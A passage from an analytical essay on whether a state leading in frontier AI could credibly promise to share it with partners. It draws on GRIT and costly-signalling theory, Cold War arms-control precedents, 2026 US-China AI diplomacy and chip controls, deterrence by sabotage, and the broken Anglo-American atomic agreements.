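In tit-for-tat, a better-known form of reciprocity, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second of which had more than 60 programs. In each round, two programs got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, it got 0 and the other got 5.

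If two states play tit-for-tat, each copying the other's last move, and both have just been hostile, they will get 1 point a round forever. A state that follows GRIT cooperates anyway. It gets 0 instead of 1 in that round, but a rival playing tit-for-tat copies the friendly move in the next, and from then on both can get 3. But a rival might also take the points and never cooperate. Compared with mutual hostility, the state would lose 3 points over three unanswered steps and the rival would gain 12, which is why Osgood wanted the early steps to be small.

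### Why a cheap step reassures nobody

Small steps may also be unconvincing. The political scientist Andrew Kydd's paper *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explain what makes a step reassuring. In his theory, a trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side, an untrustworthy state prefers to exploit, and neither side knows which kind it faces. A step reassures only if an untrustworthy state would lose too much by taking it.

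Suppose the partners in the invented game from the first section don't know whether the leading state is trustworthy and would honour the deal, or untrustworthy and would break it. Winning their trust raises a trustworthy state's payoff by 2 (from 4 to 6) and an untrustworthy state's by 5 (from 4 to 9). If a step lowers either type's payoff by 1, both will take it and the partners learn nothing. If it lowers either type's payoff by 3, only the untrustworthy state will take it. To show that the state is trustworthy, a step must therefore lower a trustworthy state's payoff by less than 2 and an untrustworthy state's by more than 5.

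Opening every large data centre to inspectors might come close to showing that a state is sincere, because a state secretly preparing to break the deal would lose the secrecy it depended on, while one with no hidden project would lose some privacy.

In Kydd's own two-round model, a state that cooperates in the first round gives up a chance to exploit the other side. If too much is at stake in that round, even a trustworthy state may be afraid to cooperate, but if little is at stake, an untrustworthy state can cooperate and wait for the second. The low-stakes case is a problem for GRIT because Osgood's early steps are small by design.

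Suppose partners think there is a 40% chance that the leading state is trustworthy, and that nine in ten trustworthy states would take a certain step. If six in ten untrustworthy states would also take it, seeing the step raises the partners' estimate only to 50%. If only one in ten would, the estimate rises to 86%.

Even a step that requires sacrifice shows only what the current government wants. It can't show what a successor will want, or what the same government will do once its lead has grown.

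### What students did in the laboratory

Psychologists tested GRIT mostly with the prisoner's dilemma (the game in Axelrod's tournaments) and similar games. Typically a student thought they were playing another student but was really playing against a script. The script might compete for several rounds to create distrust, then start announcing cooperative moves and carrying them out. The researchers counted how often the student cooperated in return.

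Svenn Lindskold reviewed this research in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1978 and found support for most of Osgood's recommendations. Announcing a cooperative move helped if the player then made it, but unconditional kindness did not help. In 1965, Gerald Shure, Robert Meeker and Earle Hansford had students play against a scripted pacifist, and most kept exploiting him even after learning about his principles. In 1967, Morton Deutsch and colleagues got the best results from a scripted player who rewarded cooperation and defended himself without counter-attacking.

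The evidence that GRIT beats simple reciprocity is more mixed. In 1968, Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick had students play an arms-race game in which they could turn missiles into factories. Students cooperated more when they played against a conciliatory script, or one that matched their own moves, than when they played against each other, but the conciliatory script did not do clearly better than the matching one. In 1978, Lindskold and Collins found that GRIT outperformed tit-for-tat with both groups and individuals.

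*One Step at a Time* (2020), a later experiment by Maoliang Ye and colleagues, tested the gradual part of the method separately. Students played in groups of four, where each person gained only if all four contributed. By the end of the main phase, roughly 61% of the groups whose stakes had risen slowly were cooperating at the highest stake, compared with about 33% of groups that had jumped from low to high stakes and 17% of groups that had started high. Nobody in this game gains by letting the others down, so the result is better evidence of how people overcome nervousness about the others than of how they resist temptation.

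None of these players could use an early win to become strong enough to do without the other side, which is what partner states fear most. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990) came closer to real rivalries by analysing several decades of recorded events between the United States, the Soviet Union and China. The three governments tended to answer cooperation with cooperation, but they also tended to keep behaving as they had before, so an isolated gesture had little effect. In Goldstein and Freeman's simulations, a long series of initiatives worked better than tit-for-tat.

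### The Cold War record

In Austria, the Soviet Union made one of the largest concessions of the Cold War. Soviet, American, British and French troops had occupied the country since 1945. In April 1953, President Eisenhower said that signing an Austrian treaty was one of the things Moscow could do to show it wanted peace. Moscow dropped its main objections in early 1955, signed the treaty that May, and had withdrawn its troops by the autumn. It also gave up a naval base in Finland and announced that it would cut its armed forces by 640,000.

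Deborah Larson's *Crisis Prevention and the Austrian State Treaty* (1987) interprets these moves as a Soviet version of GRIT and argues that the treaty helped persuade Eisenhower to attend the Geneva summit that July. But the Soviet Union did get something in return, since Austria became neutral and agreed to pay $150 million in goods for businesses the Soviets had seized. West Germany was joining NATO at the time, so Moscow may also have hoped to show Germans what neutrality could bring.

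President Kennedy's initiative in 1963 is the textbook example. On 10 June he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming American radio broadcasts. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and the United States dropped its objection to full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN. Khrushchev said he was ending production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline ten days after the speech, and on 5 August they signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests.

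Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist who studied the episode in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), regarded it as a partial and largely successful test of the theory. He also noted that most of the steps required little sacrifice. The United States had recently finished a large series of atmospheric tests, and the Soviet bombers were becoming obsolete. Other explanations also fit the timing. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China, and Khrushchev had agreed to test-ban talks before Kennedy spoke. The exchange of steps was already slowing that autumn, and Kennedy's assassination in November cut it short.

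Mikhail Gorbachev followed the rules more closely but got less in return. He announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. He extended the halt repeatedly and let an American environmental group install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in the meantime, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

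The Reagan administration refused to join the pause, saying the Soviets had rushed through their own tests just beforehand. It also wanted to test new warheads and parts of its missile defence programme, so joining would have held back the United States more than the Soviet Union. Kydd's theory suggests why the Soviet pause was unconvincing, since even an untrustworthy state could easily have stopped testing if it had just finished its tests.

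Gorbachev later took steps that an aggressive state would have found much harder to take. Under a treaty signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A year later he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 and withdraw 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. In 1989 he let the communist governments there fall. Kydd credits costly signals like these with convincing the West that the Soviet Union was not aggressive. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth put more weight on the Soviet Union's economic decline, which made retreat hard to avoid. A state with a growing lead in AI would face much less pressure of that kind.

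### The nuclear pledges of 1991

The largest exchange of unilateral steps took eight days. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines. He also took the country's strategic bombers off alert. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. By comparison, the START treaty on long-range weapons, signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate.

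The situation was unusually favourable. After the August coup against Gorbachev, American officials worried that he might lose control of thousands of small, portable warheads, so they had a strong interest in a quick Soviet response. The weapons Bush gave up had also lost much of their purpose, because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and many of the short-range missiles in West Germany could have hit only countries that were no longer enemies.

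Both sides carried out much of what they promised. The United States dismantled the last of its nuclear artillery shells in 2003, and Russia later claimed to have cut its tactical arsenal by three quarters. But the pledges included no inspections, and Russia never published enough information for others to verify its claim. American officials have said since 2004 that Russia has not fully kept its promises about weapons for its ground forces. Outside estimates put its tactical arsenal at one to two thousand warheads. The United States is now developing a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines. Bush had promised only that American vessels would not carry such weapons "under normal circumstances", so a later government could decide that circumstances had changed.

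These pledges covered weapons that both militaries could do without. A leading state could probably exchange similar pledges about its older AI models, but much less easily about its newest one.

### A ladder for the leading state

A leading state could apply Osgood's method to AI by starting with steps that reveal little and climbing only as others respond.

| Step | Can the leading state take it back? | Capability it gives away |
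|---|---|---|
| 1. Report serious AI incidents to other governments | Yes, it can stop reporting | None, if the reports leave out technical methods |
| 2. Publish its safety tests and their results | No, though it loses little | Little, unless the tests reveal how to do something dangerous |
| 3. Pause its largest training run for 90 days | Yes, apart from the lost time | None, but rivals can catch up by 90 days |
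| 4. Host foreign inspectors at one data centre | Partly, since it can expel them but they remember what they saw | Little, if they see records and machines but not training methods |
| 5. Let other states use its best model | Yes, overnight | Use of the model, and answers that rivals can train their own models on |
| 6. Take foreign engineers into the project | No, since they keep their know-how | Enough to help them build a similar system |
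| 7. Release the weights of an older model | No | The whole of that model |

The leading state starts giving away capability at step 5. Up to that point, it can resume its old policy with most of its lead intact. From step 6 onwards, it can't recover the capability it gives away, so partners would keep what they gain even if the leading state changed its mind.

Osgood's rule about defence would stop many governments before that point. If the leading state thinks its lead protects it, GRIT gives it no reason to give that lead away. It could stop at step 4 or 5 without breaking any of GRIT's rules.

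The lower steps also differ in how much they reassure partners. Almost any state would report incidents, because it wants to hear about other countries' incidents too. A 90-day pause is a greater sacrifice, but a state might time it for a period when its engineers were analysing the last run anyway, as the Soviets were accused of doing when they paused nuclear tests. Hosting inspectors probably provides the most reassurance of all the steps for what it gives up, since it gives away little and is hard for a state with a secret project. But it would reassure partners much less if inspectors could visit only one data centre, chosen by the state.

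Anthropic and OpenAI have already tried something like step 4 with their outside evaluators. OpenAI responded to Anthropic with narrower terms, which shows a weakness in letting the other side choose its own response. Both companies could claim to have reciprocated, even though Anthropic had given much more access.

### What the United States and China did in 2026

American and Chinese leaders also took some small steps in 2026, mostly through summits rather than unilateral announcements. At a May summit in Beijing, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, President Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The White House also announced a "Super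 Intelligence Dialogue", which used Trump's preferred name for AI and was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The incident channel belongs at the first step, and even that requires some preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thought an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close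 to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a version of the second step.

Six days later, the US Commerce Department released new restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will give a Chinese company more computing than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The rule also requires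 licences for certain advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

The rule could matter a lot to China. Before the rule's release, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) also describes a tacit understanding that the rule threatened, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. This was closer to reciprocal restraint than anything the summits produced. But American officials already thought China was sending too few rare-earth magnets, Beijing now thought Washington had broken the bargain, and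 without written terms neither side could easily prove its case.

Bessent was involved in both policies. He had just promoted the AI dialogue, and his department, the Treasury, had helped write the new restrictions. The press release from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Osgood wanted the other side to see a consistent pattern, and Beijing could hardly have seen one here. An American official could reply that Osgood's rules allow a country to keep its means of defence, that the chip controls are one, and that the new rule only closed a gap in them. But a government following GRIT would still have avoided tightening the controls in the week of the summit.

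China's commerce ministry called for talks and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Xi nevertheless met Trump at the airport on 18 November. At their meeting the next day, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Trump said afterwards that some safeguards, at least minimal ones, would be good. When reporters asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

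Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China win the AI race.

Bessent later said that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. An untrustworthy state could make the same promise without giving anything up, so by Kydd's test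 it should reassure nobody. The promise may still be useful if it gives officers on both sides a reason to object to an automated system.

None of this was an offer to share a frontier project. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Trump as telling reporters on his return, "Whoever wins SI wins." In the same article Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, says Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage. Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would rule out MacAskill's plan to put half of a shared project's chips in partner countries.

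Some Chinese analysts don't expect sharing either. Liu Chong, for example, holds that the two countries can cooperate on AI safety without sharing model parameters (weights). That makes the early steps easier to take, since neither government has to give up anything it is competing for. But the steps could all succeed and still leave China with no part in the American project.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports Trump telling Xi at the start of the Shenzhen meeting that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump had about two years left in office. The new Congress was due to sit in January, and Democrats had already signalled that they would press for stricter controls on the chips China could buy.

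## The case that no device binds the leading state

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. Sceptics think every offer to share a frontier AI project is ultimately a promise of this kind, however many treaties, keys and locks surround it.

1. Nobody can force a great power to obey a ruling. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations for arming rebels and mining its harbours. Washington vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid.
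2. The leading state already has most of what it needs for a breach. The main data centres stand on its territory, most of the engineers live under its laws, and they know how to train the next model even if partners have locked the current one.
3. As its AI improves, it needs its partners less, so a penalty that looked large at signing may be small by the time it matters.
4. A device works only if somebody can make a breach hurt. Partners can't use a split key without chips to run the model on, and an expiring licence won't stop a state that can get unlocked chips.
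5. The partners' real protection is therefore whatever power they keep outside the deal. Once that power has gone, the devices are useless.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) similarly expect states to renege on treaties that are not backed by a threat of force. If the sceptics are right, partners should spend less effort on drafting agreements and more on building their own power.

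### What the chip countries could withhold

Several partner states supply inputs that an AI project can't do without. Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), so one missing input can halt production. These suppliers can be hard to replace. According to Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while every item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59.

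The times in this table are rough estimates, since nobody has tried such a cut-off against the United States.

| Supplier | What it provides | When a cut-off would start to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced AI chips, made by TSMC | Within weeks, as deliveries stop |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips need | Within months, as stocks run out |
| Japan | Silicon wafers and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits | Within months, as stocks run out |
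| Netherlands and Germany | Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and their optics | After a year or more, or sooner if engineers also stop servicing installed machines |

Taiwan could pressure the United States the fastest, but in Forethought's plan, MacAskill leaves it out of the founding members to make Chinese participation more likely. Japan's chipmaking materials mostly go to factories in Asia, so Japan would have to hurt TSMC to hurt the United States.

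A cut-off also leaves the chips already in American data centres running. Suppose the leading state has 10 million chips and expects to add another 10 million over the next year. If all deliveries stop on the day it breaks the deal, it will have a third fewer chips than planned after six months and half as many after a year. But if its algorithms become three times as efficient in that year, it will still have three times the effective computing it started with.

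The United States could retaliate. Asian chip factories depend on American equipment and design software, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines, builds their light sources in California. Each side could therefore stop the other's chipmaking. The partners' position will weaken further as TSMC and Intel make more advanced chips in Arizona.

MacAskill lists other threats. The chip countries could supply China instead, and any partner could close its market to American AI products. Some could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war. He offers these as reasons for the United States to join, at a time when it still needs other countries. Partners would also need the threats to work years later, when access to their markets might matter much less. Even today, market access gives them limited influence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power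 Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that countries without a frontier developer can influence how companies deploy models, but can't regulate how they build them.

### Would the partners carry out the threat?

In the invented game from the first section, the leading state gains 3 by breaking the deal. Suppose a chip cut-off would lower its payoff by 5 and the partners' by 2, through lost sales and weaker American protection. The leading state will keep the deal only if it thinks the partners are more than 60% likely to impose the cut-off. Once the deal is broken, the partners will find a cut-off worthwhile only if they see more than a one in three chance that it will win back the 6 they get from an honoured deal. That chance falls as the leading state's lead grows.

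Belfield gives the main reason to doubt these devices, which is that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence against China. If Washington threatened to withdraw that support, they would have to defend themselves or rely on British or French nuclear weapons, and he finds both doubtful.

MacAskill answers that the threats need not be very credible if the partners ask for little. Suppose they accept a smaller share, so that honouring the deal brings the leading state 8 instead of 6. A breach would then gain it only 1, and a 20% chance of a cut-off would cancel that out. So partners with weak threats can still get a deal that holds, but on worse terms for themselves.

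China has shown that a supplier can make the United States change course. In April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of rare-earth magnets, and within weeks Ford had to close a Chicago factory for lack of them. Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May, then lifted the restrictions in July as part of a deal to resume magnet exports. But unlike China, Japan and South Korea host American troops and depend on them for their security.

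### A project of the partners' own

Partners who doubt they could punish a breach can instead prepare to withstand one. Belfield describes a joint project without the United States, which could combine the Dutch and East Asian chip industries, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Withholding these resources from an American project would also slow it relative to China's.

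Belfield calls this very much a second-best option. He cites reports that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years, or €14–20 billion a year. He estimates that preparing for a frontier training run in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But even a project that left the partners a year or two behind would give them something to fall back on after a breach, so they would have less to fear from joining.

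The ban on outside frontier training in Forethought's plan would remove most of this insurance. Partners could still keep a team in practice with the smaller training runs the draft treaty allows, ready to scale up if the deal collapsed. The leading state would probably object, since the team could use what its colleagues had learned inside the shared project.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". Rival states have built particle accelerators and a space station together, but frontier AI has far greater military value, and he thinks the risk of espionage and theft would be too high.

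Belfield instead proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies, modelled on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Allies would share the costs and supply chips, researchers or energy. The data centres would be in the United States, under American security. The members would start with a pilot and decide every year or two whether to pay for the next, larger stage. He ranks this above a purely private or purely American project for safety, legitimacy and keeping the peace, but last for feasibility.

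He expects the US government to make the decisions. Allies could object or leave, but would have no formal vote. A sceptic could accept this design because it relies on the allies' ability to stop contributing rather than on their ability to outvote the United States. Paying in stages also helps, since the allies can withhold a payment each time the project needs new chips.

The F-35 programme shows how far that protects a partner. Turkey helped pay for the aircraft, and its companies made about 900 of the parts. After Turkey took delivery of a Russian air-defence system in July 2019, the United States expelled it from the programme, and Turkey never received its jets. The Pentagon wanted to replace the Turkish suppliers by the following spring but had to go on buying some parts from them well after that. Being a supplier made the break slower and more awkward for Washington without preventing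 it. (Washington would say that Turkey broke faith first.)

### Threatening to disable a runaway project

China has less control over American chip supplies than the allies do, but it has more means of attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a theory of deterrence based on the threat of attack, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that if one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project. The response could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. If both sides expect this, neither should make the bid. A partner in a shared project could make the same threat against a leading state that seized the project for itself, but sabotage would only let the partner stop the project.

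Critics doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest fully autonomous AI research as the trigger. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a state could approach any line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. For example, nobody could name the day on which the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic became alarming. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated, without giving an exact threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

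Rivals also have to be able to see what the leading state is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the theory's supporters admit. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds the theory circular, because states are supposed to gain inspections by threatening sabotage, but they can't tell when the threat applies without inspections. Partners in a shared project could avoid this problem if they already had inspectors or engineers inside it.

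Sabotage might only cause delay. MIRI notes that developers could return to an earlier saved version of a damaged model, and that the Stuxnet worm probably hit only about 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises the MIRI author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a state that stops its project loses it just as surely as one that is attacked, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined state, which would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods.

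The attackers also have reasons to hold back. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also finds the threat unconvincing and recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who is responsible. But anonymous sabotage is less useful for enforcing an agreement, because the leading state needs to know which breach it is being punished for and how to make the attacks stop.

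Better defences against sabotage could make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, rivals would have only missile strikes left to threaten. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient so that the country can avoid an all-out race. Greater resilience might well calm relations with China, but partners who relied on threats of sabotage would lose leverage.

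### What devices add to outside power

The third step of the sceptics' argument also counts against their own remedies, because outside power weakens as the lead grows, just as commitment devices do. A leading state that no longer needs its partners has less to fear from a chip cut-off, and one with much better cyber defences has less to fear from sabotage.

Some devices also create outside power, such as a copy of the weights or a data centre on a partner's soil. The fourth step is therefore a much stronger argument against votes and promises than against devices that divide possession.

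Where partners have some outside power but not enough to bind the leading state, a device may make up the shortfall. Suppose the leading state needs eight months after a breach to do without foreign chips, and a cut-off takes a year to hurt it, so the threat is empty. If licences, lawsuits and the loss of foreign operators slow it down by six months, it needs 14 months, and the cut-off starts to hurt two months before it is ready. Devices also help partners act together. Eight governments are unlikely to cut off supplies while they are still arguing about whether a breach has occurred. A treaty that defines a missed weights deposit as a breach, and lists the response, gives them a date and a fact to act on.

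The second step assumes that the staff will do as their government tells them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Engineers on a government project would face stronger pressure to obey, but a head of government who wanted to seize a shared project would still need their help. The episode also casts doubt on legal devices, since the employees overrode the board that was meant to control the company.

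MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse to accept kill switches. This suggests that he expects them to have some effect, since a leading state would lose little by granting devices that did nothing. A sceptic could reply that Washington would object anyway, because a switch might fail by accident or fall into a hostile government's hands.

### What would count as evidence

Most governments keep agreements when doing so serves their interests, so ordinary compliance doesn't show whether a commitment device binds the leading state. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat, but that example is ambiguous because Washington expected its technological lead to shrink, so doing this may have served its interests anyway.

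The sceptics' case would be weaker if a leading state handed over something valuable, such as its newest weights, when its partners could no longer hurt it. It would also be weaker if a court, a legislature or the project's own engineers, with no foreign threat behind them, stopped a head of government from taking back a shared project.

The case for commitment devices would be weaker if a leading state got past a well-designed lock within days, or if its own courts and legislators let an open breach go unchallenged. It would also be weaker if partners with a veto over chip licences kept signing renewals after a breach because they were afraid to stop. But this would also undercut sceptics who rely on supply threats, since a government too frightened to withhold a signature is unlikely to withhold chips.

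## Do promises to share outlast the leaders who made them?

Sharing a frontier AI project could take ten years or more, so the offer would have to survive several changes of government. If each new head of government had a 20% chance of repudiating the offer, it would have about an even chance of surviving three of them. Records of past treaties give some evidence on whether 20% is realistic. The closest precedent is the American promise to share atomic energy with Britain, which failed within sixteen months of the death of the president who made it.

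### An atomic promise that Congress never saw

President Roosevelt had already gone back on an earlier version of the promise himself. In June 1942 he and Churchill agreed, without writing anything down, to develop the bomb as equal partners. That December Roosevelt approved his advisers' plan to give Britain only the information it could use during the war, and the exchange almost stopped. After months of complaints from Churchill, the two men signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943.

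Under the agreement, neither country could use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to third parties. The United States promised full exchange between scientists working on the same parts of the project, which brought the British Mission to Los Alamos. In return, Churchill let the American president decide what share of the industrial and commercial benefits Britain should have after the war.

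That concession made much of the agreement's post-war value depend on whoever was president. The Hyde Park memorandum, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed in September 1944, went much further by promising that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". The United States therefore could not properly end it alone.

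Roosevelt told almost nobody about the memorandum. When British officials raised it in June 1945, two months after his death, the Americans could not find their copy. Britain sent a photocopy, but General Groves, who ran the American project, doubted it was genuine. The original turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide. Someone had apparently filed it there because "tube alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, sounded like naval equipment.

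Churchill lost office in July 1945, so within four months of Roosevelt's death neither signatory was in power. Their successors, Truman and Attlee, signed a new statement in November that called for "full and effective cooperation", but they interpreted it differently. Britain wanted help building an atomic plant. Groves objected that a new secret deal would violate the United Nations Charter, which requires members to register their treaties. Truman narrowed the promise in April 1946, before Congress had legislated on the matter, by telling Attlee that the statement did not oblige the United States to help.

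On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. It prohibited exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and it tightly restricted information about weapons. Few members of Congress knew of a promise to Britain, so nobody could argue in the debate for keeping it. News that February of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had also made sharing much less popular.

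Churchill said that Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the Act, told him in 1952 that Congress would not have passed the Act if members had seen the Quebec Agreement. McMahon may have said this out of politeness. When senior members of Congress did learn of the agreement in 1947, some were furious that Roosevelt had given Britain a say over the use of an American weapon. In January 1948 Britain gave up that right and two years of its share of Congolese uranium in return for information in nine limited areas. Earlier disclosure might have led Congress to renegotiate the promise rather than honour it, but Britain would at least have known Congress's position before it merged its programme with the American one.

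The 1946 Act also outlasted the government that passed it. Truman's officials discussed closer cooperation with Britain in 1949, but the arrest of the spy Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 ended the talks. Congress loosened the law slightly in 1954 and much further in July 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Eisenhower had promised Macmillan, the British prime minister, to seek a change. The amended Act let the United States share weapons information with allies that had made "substantial progress" on weapons of their own, a test that only Britain met at the time. The two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement the day after the change became law, and every president since has kept it.

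Like the Quebec Agreement, the 1958 agreement was an executive agreement, which the president can make without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. But it was public, and Congress had changed the law to permit it and had a chance to reject it. Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb the previous November, so the United States had less to protect by refusing. A partner that had closed its own programme in return for a share in the American one would not have qualified under the 1958 law.

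### Eighteen days in June 2026

Congress took months to write the 1946 law that cut Britain off from American nuclear information, but eighty years later the Commerce Department used a letter to cut off every foreign user of two AI models.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so American customers lost access too.

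Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary.

The order made no exception for allies. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Power and water companies and other organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

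| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 15–16 June | G7 countries discuss access for "trusted partners" |
| 26 June | The department allows Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, with their foreign staff and Anthropic's |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
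| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, and Mythos 5 remains limited to approved American organisations |

#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two existing powers, described in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence when its products might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

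Both powers were being stretched. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. No one had used the military-intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the government worked out its position by enforcing it, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule.

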